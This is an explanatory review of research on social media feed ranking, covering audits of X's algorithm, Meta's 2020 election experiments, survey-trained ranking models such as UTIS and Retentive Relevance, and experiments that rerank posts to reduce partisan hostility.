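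For every tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. A dash means the question applied only to political tweets.

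| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In ranked timelines, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in chronological ones. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. GPT-4 judged the same tweets and found the same pattern, so the results don't depend only on how partisan readers interpret a tweet.

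Readers felt more of every emotion the survey measured when they saw the ranked timeline, including happiness (+0.12), sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the timeline to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test their algorithms for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

Economists call what people say they want their *stated preferences* and what their behaviour suggests they want their *revealed preferences*. Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so revealed preferences favour it. Participants' stated preferences favoured the ranked tweets only slightly over the chronological ones, and for political tweets they favoured the chronological timeline.

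The design gives strong evidence of amplification because it compares two timelines for the same person at the same moment, so differences in taste between users can't explain the result. But the algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, since people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write what it ranks highly. Both effects would make the algorithm's total influence larger than the gap between the timelines. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, although most of the political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

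Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to study which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of these 376 people and the ranked timelines of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whichever party the participant supported. The advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and its verification status.

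This is consistent with the algorithm rewarding provocation rather than a political position. However, if Musk mostly interacted with right-leaning accounts, his attention may be one way they gained their advantage, and adjusting for it would hide that.

### Ranking the same tweets by what users asked for

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the survey answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the timeline, with ties broken at random.

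Compared with the ranked timeline, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both timelines. How readers felt about either side afterwards also did not differ significantly between the two.

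People who choose their own political tweets may therefore end up with a feed that is more agreeable but no more civil. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, showed people more of the other side. In the ranked timelines, 16% of political tweets came from the other side and 50% from the reader's own side, compared with 11% and 48% in the chronological timelines. But the tweets the algorithm selected made readers think worse of the other side.

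A small change to the new timeline avoided much of this side effect. When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put those without hostility first instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers for about twenty tweets.

The re-ranking shows what these users' answers imply for these tweets, but not what a platform could achieve. The researchers had each person's answers before they ranked anything, whereas a live service would have to predict them. They also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Polite tweets from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to ask for more of them. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that feeds users rank by their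 own values also differ substantially from engagement-driven ones.

### Which values does the feed amplify?

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked beyond single tweets and examined whether the feed promotes what people say they care about in general. In their study of 715 American users, they identified replies as the action least in line with people's values.

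In September and October 2024, the participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how each value changed a post's chance of reaching the For You feed, using only posts from accounts the participant followed. This excluded the posts from strangers that the For You feed also contains.

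They compared rankings of the 19 values using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The correlation between people's own values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15.

The second correlation, −0.15, is weakly negative. It means that if two of the 19 values are picked at random, the algorithm favours the one the user ranks lower about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored values altogether. An algorithm meant to find what people want among posts they have already chosen should do better than chance.

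The values that gained most were conformity to rules, security and tradition, while posts about caring, dependability and nature lost visibility. The table gives the correlations with users' own values by party:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought it amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
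| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both samples. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both samples and changed sign between them, which suggests that the feed was roughly neutral towards their values. Users of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm suited them.

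The comparison appears to use one set of amplification figures for all users. If so, it shows that the feed's general tendencies fit Democrats' values badly, not that the algorithm learned what a particular Democrat cares about and promoted the opposite.

### Are replies to blame?

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue with posts they dislike. X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. An angry reply would therefore bring the user more posts like the one they replied to, some of which would provoke further replies.

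The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65. The correlations between people's replies and their values were also close to zero. The researchers call for a causal test, and Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and that finding out why Democrats saw more ragebait would take more research.

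Stanford's article about the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the paper and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement, suggest the opposite.

Automated accounts can test for amplification without recruiting users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, using one of 14 invented personalities to decide whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The For You feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed did. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it reduced them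 for right-leaning accounts. These results agree with the studies of real people, but automated accounts have no satisfaction to measure. None of them wrote replies either, so the test can't show whether replies cause the amplification.

All these audits use data from 2023 and 2024, before X introduced a new ranker in 2026 that gives replies less weight. Li and Gao's simulation suggests that the new weights alone might change little. But the new model also makes different predictions, and only a new audit could show whether the feed still amplifies the same posts.

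### People who want better news than they click on

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports an experiment in which young Americans had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same kinds of sources, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference.

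One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post on a real platform had led to an unwanted flood of similar posts.

The study can't show how common this gap is. The final sample was 20 people aged 18 to 24, and the researchers excluded anyone without a gap. The threshold for having a gap was also low. Participants qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or less. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave a partisan post one coin may have been nearly indifferent to it rather than keen to avoid it.

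In interviews, the same people each arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. People put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds mixed left and right content about as much as the engagement ranking did.

That mix contrasts with the re-ranked Twitter timelines, where ranking by people's answers removed much of the other side's content. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else and explain their choices to an interviewer, which encourages people to think about fairness. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves. Both kinds of answer count as stated preferences, so a platform that decided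 to follow stated preferences would still have to choose which question to ask.

Recommending what people actually want and recommending what they ideally want can also produce different kinds of satisfaction. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared the two. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off, and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Enjoyment and a sense of time well spent are both reasonable meanings of satisfaction, so which recommender satisfied people more depends on which meaning is used.

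### When Meta changed the feed

Meta and outside academics ran several large randomised experiments together during the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, the switch did not significantly change their political knowledge, positions on issues or hostility towards the other party.

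Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but showed people less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, such content made up an average of 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language. Eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility between parties and belief in false claims, did not measurably change, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

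A third experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election. It found no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

Meta employees worked on these studies, but under the agreement the company could not block publication, and the lead academics controlled the analysis. Meta's 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election are a more serious problem, because they meant that the control group in the chronological-feed experiment was not using the ordinary algorithm. If the changes reduced divisive content, the experiment would understate the difference between a chronological feed and Facebook's normal feed.

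### How both sets of findings can be true

Milli and colleagues asked how a tweet made people feel about the other side immediately after they read it. The Meta studies asked about general attitudes weeks or months later. A post can annoy someone briefly without changing a long-held opinion. The effect sizes also can't be compared directly, because 0.17 standard deviations in one study is relative to the spread of reactions to timelines, while 0.12 in the other is relative to the spread of attitudes between people.

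The changes in political content on Facebook were also small. Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw and that 55% of it came from like-minded sources, so about four in every hundred posts were political and like-minded. If these fell by a third, like the rest of the like-minded content, the treatment removed little more than one political post in every hundred posts seen. X users come to the service for politics much more often than Facebook users do.

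Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes several things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. People on Meta's chronological feeds spent less time there and, on Facebook, saw less incivility, but they also saw more political content and more content from unreliable sources. A null result for the whole switch therefore doesn't mean that each change has no effect. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an independent experiment that moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's ranked feed affected hostility between parties.

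The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching an algorithm off may also come too late to undo its influence. This may apply to Meta's participants, most of whom had probably used ranked feeds for years. However, switching the algorithm on in the X experiment did not change hostility between parties either, which agrees with the Meta results.

An experiment on individuals also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. If a few thousand people get a chronological feed, publishers and politicians still write for the algorithm that everyone else uses. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) adds that a chronological feed can make a debate as a whole less segregated even where individual attitudes show no change.

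Most importantly, political attitudes are different from satisfaction, since a person can dislike the political posts in a feed for three months and still hold the same views at the end. The Meta results are evidence against the claim that ranked feeds quickly make people more polarised, but not against the finding that users did not want the political tweets Twitter picked for them.

To test whether ranking makes people less satisfied, researchers would need to assign feeds at random, record what users do, and ask them how satisfied they are. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) combined behavioral and survey data for five redesigned rankings. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to such a test of X's own ranking. Switching it on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly affected users' life satisfaction. Life satisfaction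 is an insensitive measure because it also depends on health, work and family, so a feed could waste an hour a day without changing it much.

In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Participants' well-being improved, but their political knowledge fell. Deactivation removes friends' posts, groups and news along with the ranking algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm had reduced their well-being.

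## Can surveys and other objectives bring the training signal closer to satisfaction?

A platform can ask users what they think of their feeds, as researchers have done. But it can ask about only a tiny share of the videos it shows before the questions annoy users, and ranking requires a score for every candidate video. Some companies therefore train a model to predict how each user would answer, and use the prediction in ranking alongside the usual engagement signals.

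### How a few answers can score every video

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which helps rank short videos on Facebook. Every day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce each answer to yes or no, which loses some detail but removes some noise.

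This produces thousands of answers a day, far too few to teach a large model which videos each of millions of people will like. But Facebook's main ranking model already predicts users' actions from a huge record of past behaviour, so UTIS can be a small model. It takes those predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user and the video, and learns how they relate to the survey answers.

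A toy version has three inputs and only four numbers to learn:

P(match) = σ(−0.5 + 4 · P(like) + P(finish) − 2 · P(skip))

| Video | P(like) | P(finish) | P(skip) | Predicted chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 2% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Woodworking | 20% | 40% | 20% | 57% |

A few thousand answers are enough to estimate four numbers well, and the model can then score any video that the main model has scored. In this invented example, people are more likely to watch the gossip clip to the end, but the woodworking clip gets the higher score because likes are better evidence of a match than watching to the end.

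The same design limits what the survey can add. Two videos with the same features and the same predicted behaviour get the same score, even if viewers are glad they watched one and regret watching the other. The survey mainly changes how the company interprets behaviour.

Meta adds the UTIS score to the value formula in the last stage of ranking, where videos with a high score get a modest boost and those with a low score move down. It also uses the scores in earlier stages to revise each user's interest profile and, through distillation, to train the models that retrieve candidates.

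### From 48.3% to 63.2%

Meta had previously used hand-written rules to infer users' interests. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches these rules identified, and UTIS raised this share, called *precision*, to 63.2%. *Recall*, the share of true matches that the method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together these figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the surveyed videos a match. For every 1,000 videos, the results work out roughly as follows:

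| Method | Videos picked as matches | Correct picks | Wrong picks | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 369 | 178 | 191 | 215 |
| UTIS | 411 | 260 | 151 | 133 |

The rules were a weak baseline, since calling every video a mismatch would have been right slightly more often, 61% of the time. UTIS is clearly better, but more than a third of its picks are wrong, which is a good reason to give its score only modest weight.

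Meta then ran a live test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The change in ratings is the most useful result because people were rating videos they saw under the new ranking. It shows that optimising the predicted survey answers improved the real ones, at least at this strength of optimisation.

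However, Meta is reporting on its own product, without giving margins of error or defining total engagement. A rise of 5.2% would be very large for a mature app. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant, though the two measures may not be comparable. The survey in the test also used the same question that the engineers had trained the model on, so a better score is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a better score on a different question would be.

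### Which question should a platform ask?

A video can match someone's interests and still waste their time. In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta study published at a 2026 conference on social media, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions shown right after a recommended video. They collected answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 on an unnamed social media platform.

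They then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount of recommended video. Their basic model used 28 days of the person's history, the same day's activity, the video's topic and the person's response to it. The table shows its accuracy before and after adding the answer to each question, given here in shortened form:

| Question | Answers collected | Accuracy of predicting next-day return |
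|---|---|---|
| None (basic model) | – | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Does the video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Will you return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people with little recorded history. Bakhshi and colleagues call this measure *Retentive Relevance*, and argue that a stated intention contains information that clicks and likes do not.

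Other companies ask users about bad experiences. *USM* (2024), a paper from TikTok, points out that recommenders learn mostly from positive signals because negative ones are scarce. TikTok's method surveys users in the feed about unpleasant content, trains a model on their answers and uses the model's predictions in ranking.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users whether a video was worth their time:

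| Group | Asked | Answered | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 | 35 |
| Light users | 500 | 10 | 4 |

The raw result is 39 out of 60, or 65%. But heavy users answered 10% of the time and light users 2% of the time, so each heavy user's answer should count for 10 people and each light user's for 50. The corrected result is (35 × 10 + 4 × 50)/1,000, or 55%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, using the probability of answering instead of the probability of showing an item.

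Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each person's probability of answering the survey from their age, region, activity and time on the platform. They chose the estimates so that the weighted respondents would resemble everyone who was asked, and trimmed extreme values. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every trait included.

Reweighting survey answers can't remove bias from traits the model leaves out. If annoyed viewers tend to swipe the survey away, the light users who answer will be happier than those who don't, and giving their answers more weight won't correct for that.

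The surveys avoided another bias because they appeared at random, whether the person had watched the video or skipped it. Asking only people who finished a video would have left out most of those who disliked it. But every answer concerned a video that the recommender had shown, so the surveys provided no direct evidence about the rest of the catalogue.

### Does wanting more mean being satisfied?

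Asking users how likely they are to return measures something closer to retention than to satisfaction. Someone who regrets spending every evening on an app can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. In the party example, this is like asking the guest whether he would eat another bowl of chips, when the host needs to know whether he would be glad to have eaten it.

The comparison between the three questions supports this reading. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking about satisfaction, yet the answers didn't improve predictions of whether people returned. One video may matter too little to affect whether someone visits the next day. Habit may also matter more than satisfaction, in which case a service could increase retention without making its users happier.

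The three measures overlap. When Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within a content category, Retentive Relevance had a correlation of 0.63 with whether the videos were worth the user's time and 0.58 with whether they matched the user's interests. It correlated more strongly with "worth your time" for practical content, such as lessons and home repairs (0.69 against 0.55), and with "matches your interests" for celebrities, fashion and technology (0.65 against 0.51).

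In an October 2025 draft, Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) criticized engagement signals for missing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the published version, they narrowed the stated goal to capturing whether a recommendation "supports future return to the platform", which is closer to what the study measured.

### Putting the answer into the ranking

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the answer for any user and video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive, the two unlikely answers as negative, and left out neutral ones. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

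- above 0.76, add α
- between 0.38 and 0.76, change nothing
- below 0.38, subtract β · (0.38 − p)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, for instance, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.60 is unchanged, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.10. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would be ones people wanted more of. For demotion, they required only 60% to be unwanted, so up to 40% of demoted videos could be ones the user would have welcomed.

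In a 14-day test of the new ranking on live traffic, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the gain was barely distinguishable from zero. (The paper calls these changes percentage points, but that can't be right for a count of sessions.) The rate of likes rose by 0.17% and the rate of skips fell by 0.19%. Reported content fell by 1.4%, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

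The drop in complaints is good evidence that people saw fewer videos they disliked. It was much larger than the rise in sessions, which suggests that the demotions mattered more than the boosts, although the test didn't measure their effects separately. The test measured retention, engagement and content quality, but it included no survey of whether users were more satisfied. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week test don't establish longer-term value to users.

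### When the survey score becomes a target

A predicted survey answer is also a proxy, so it can become less accurate once a platform ranks by it. Suppose a platform boosts videos that a model predicts viewers will want more of, and the prediction is right for 86% of the ordinary videos it boosts but only 30% of a certain kind of slick compilation. If these compilations are 10% of boosted videos, the model is right 80% of the time. If creators notice that the compilations do well and make more of them, until they are 40% of boosted videos, the model's accuracy falls to 64%, though it would still be 80% on the original test data.

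Creators can't influence survey answers as easily as they can ask for likes, because they don't know which viewers will be surveyed. But they can imitate the features that earn a high predicted score. Users could also distort the results. The listeners who pressed "like" to shape their later recommendations might choose survey answers for the same reason if they thought the survey affected their feed.

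A platform can look for this problem by continuing to survey random viewers after the new ranking goes live, as Meta does, and comparing the answers with the predictions. It could also keep one question out of training. If a model trained on "matches your interests" also raised the share of people who said the videos were worth their time, that would be much stronger evidence of satisfaction. Limiting how far the new ranking can move from the old one would also help, because the survey model is most reliable for the kinds of videos covered by its survey data.

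### Predicting a result that takes months

Retentive Relevance is an example of a *surrogate*, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. Surrogates are attractive because a team can't wait three months to judge every change. The usual method is to learn from old data how the long-term outcome depends on early behaviour, then apply that relationship to the early behaviour under a new policy:

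predicted long-term value = Σ_s P(s | new policy) · y(s)

Here s is a pattern of early behaviour, and y(s) is the average long-term outcome among past users who behaved that way. Suppose 70% of people who save an image in their first week still use the app three months later, compared with 50% of the others. If a new ranking raises the share of people who save an image in their first week from 20% to 25%, predicted three-month retention rises from 54% to 55%.

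The prediction is correct only if the new policy affects retention through saves alone and saves still predict retention as they did before. It can fail through causal Goodhart. For example, if the extra saves are wallpapers that people save and forget, the new savers may be no more likely to stay than before, which would leave true retention at 54%.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective surrogate used at Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins. The method connects each save to later visits in which the person returned to the saved Pin. If someone saves a cake recipe and a photo of a kitchen but returns only to the recipe, the recipe is better evidence of what brings people back. Rewarding every save that preceded a return visit would credit both equally.

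Pinterest used the method to rank related Pins for more than 500 million users, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%, or about half a million people if the gain applied to all of them. A revisit is also more deliberate than a click, since the person went back to something they already knew. But in the analysis, people revisited some topics more than others, including visually attractive ones, so the measure could undervalue items that are useful only once, such as a repair guide that solves the problem on the first reading.

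### Moving hostile posts down the feed

All these objectives are still meant to bring users back or predict what they will say about a post. Other researchers have ranked posts to achieve a chosen effect on society. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed, sent it to a language model, and displayed the posts in a new order.

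The model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased judgement of political facts. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American participants. After three days with their normal feeds, some saw hostile posts pushed far down the feed for a week, and others saw extra ones at random places in it. Each group had its own control group. The table shows the differences from those controls, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100:

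| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The change in warmth was about equal to three years of the long-term trend in the United States, and it was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the group with fewer hostile posts. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

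The experiment may have found an effect where Meta's election studies found none because it changed more of the relevant content. Showing Facebook users less from like-minded sources removed only slightly more than one political post per hundred posts they saw. Piccardi and colleagues moved somewhat less than a tenth of the feed out of easy view, and chose posts for their hostility rather than their source. They also excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics.

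Whether engagement fell is less clear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a 2024 preprint, reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of what they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance in a sample of 727. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, so engagement probably fell a little.

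### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. The organisers invited proposals for better rankings, had a panel of experts judge them, and used three of them alongside two designs of their own. A browser extension applied these five rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group of 2,729 kept the ordinary rankings.

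*Bridging* posts, in this study, are ones likely to help people understand each other across a divide, for instance because they show curiosity or compassion. The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of *affective polarisation*, which combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from the other one:

| Ranking | What it did | People | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
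|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts up | 1,312 | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones both parties should value | 1,433 | not significant |
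| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and varied sources | 1,444 | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The paper compares this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures only the change in warmth towards the other party.

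The average effect is small, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. The organisers planned to examine ten outcomes, and polarisation passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The differences between the five rankings are too small to show which works best. But all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A platform that used these rankings for everyone might see a larger effect, because creators would have a reason to post differently.

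Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize engagement, so a change can help society without hurting the company. Since the extension altered all three feeds at once, some people may also have moved from Facebook and Reddit to X, so a platform that made the change alone might get a different result.

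### Less polarised but slightly less happy

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with a four-question index falling by 0.038 standard deviations. The evidence for this decline was stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarisation. Most of the decline in the index came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), although Add News was also among the best rankings for reducing polarisation.

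*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer". The organisers also hadn't refined the rankings with users beforehand, whereas a company would have. The paper adds that both rankings brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

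The trade-off may be avoidable. Moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on the social network Bluesky. A feed designed to diversify the extremity of political posts showed people less toxic content than an engagement-based ranking, without making their overall experience worse.

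Even so, the Challenge gives a good reason to measure satisfaction separately from social benefit. Time spent on X rose while reported experience across the platforms fell, so measures of engagement and polarisation would not have shown that people liked their feeds a little less.

### Letting people set the weights

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets each user choose the objective. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of 19 basic values, and the user chooses a weight for each value. A post's score is a weighted sum, like the value formula, but its terms describe the post instead of predicting what the user will do.

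Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about volunteering that rates 3 for caring and 1 for achievement scores 2.5. A boast about a promotion that rates 0 for caring and 3 for achievement scores −1.5, regardless of how many people would stop to read it.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people tried to tell their value-ranked feed from the engagement-ranked one, using posts from their own X accounts. They could, but it became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty levelled off. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the two orders was 0.06, so any two posts were in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

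These results show that people can see their choices in the feed, but not that they would be happier with such a feed after a month. Someone might ask for posts about caring and learning, then find the feed dull. The method is also less convenient than an ordinary recommender, since people have to think about what they want, and setting 19 weights is more work than pressing "like".

### Who chooses?

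A company that trains on survey answers still chooses the objective, because it picks the question and decides how much the answers count. Meta could have trained on "worth your time", but it built UTIS around interests and Retentive Relevance around coming back. Both are reasonable business choices, and both increased engagement in Meta's tests. A case where improving survey results lowered engagement would be more revealing, because the company would have to decide how much engagement to give up.

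The choice is more sensitive when the objectives are political. Piccardi and colleagues relied on other researchers' list of threats to democracy. The Challenge relied on expert judges and its organisers, and Google's Jigsaw unit provided some of the funding for two rankings. The Challenge's researchers say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it, and acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions.

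Both studies had their participants' consent, which a platform might not seek. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants did not notice any change in their experience, and showing people more hostility had about as large an effect as showing them less. A company or government could use the same technique to turn people against each other without their realising it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that the team reordered posts rather than removing them because of concerns about censorship. But users may never see a post moved far down a long feed.

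Giving users control over their feeds avoids some of these objections, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the X experiment as a step towards such control. Yet people may use it to make their feeds more agreeable without making them less hostile to opponents, which is what happened when Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter users' feeds by the users' own answers. If they do, reducing hostility requires overriding what users asked for or persuading them to ask for something else.

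Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that outsiders have built. Members of the Challenge team are developing GreenEarth, open-source software for creating such feeds, so that people can try a less polarising ranking and leave it if they don't like it.
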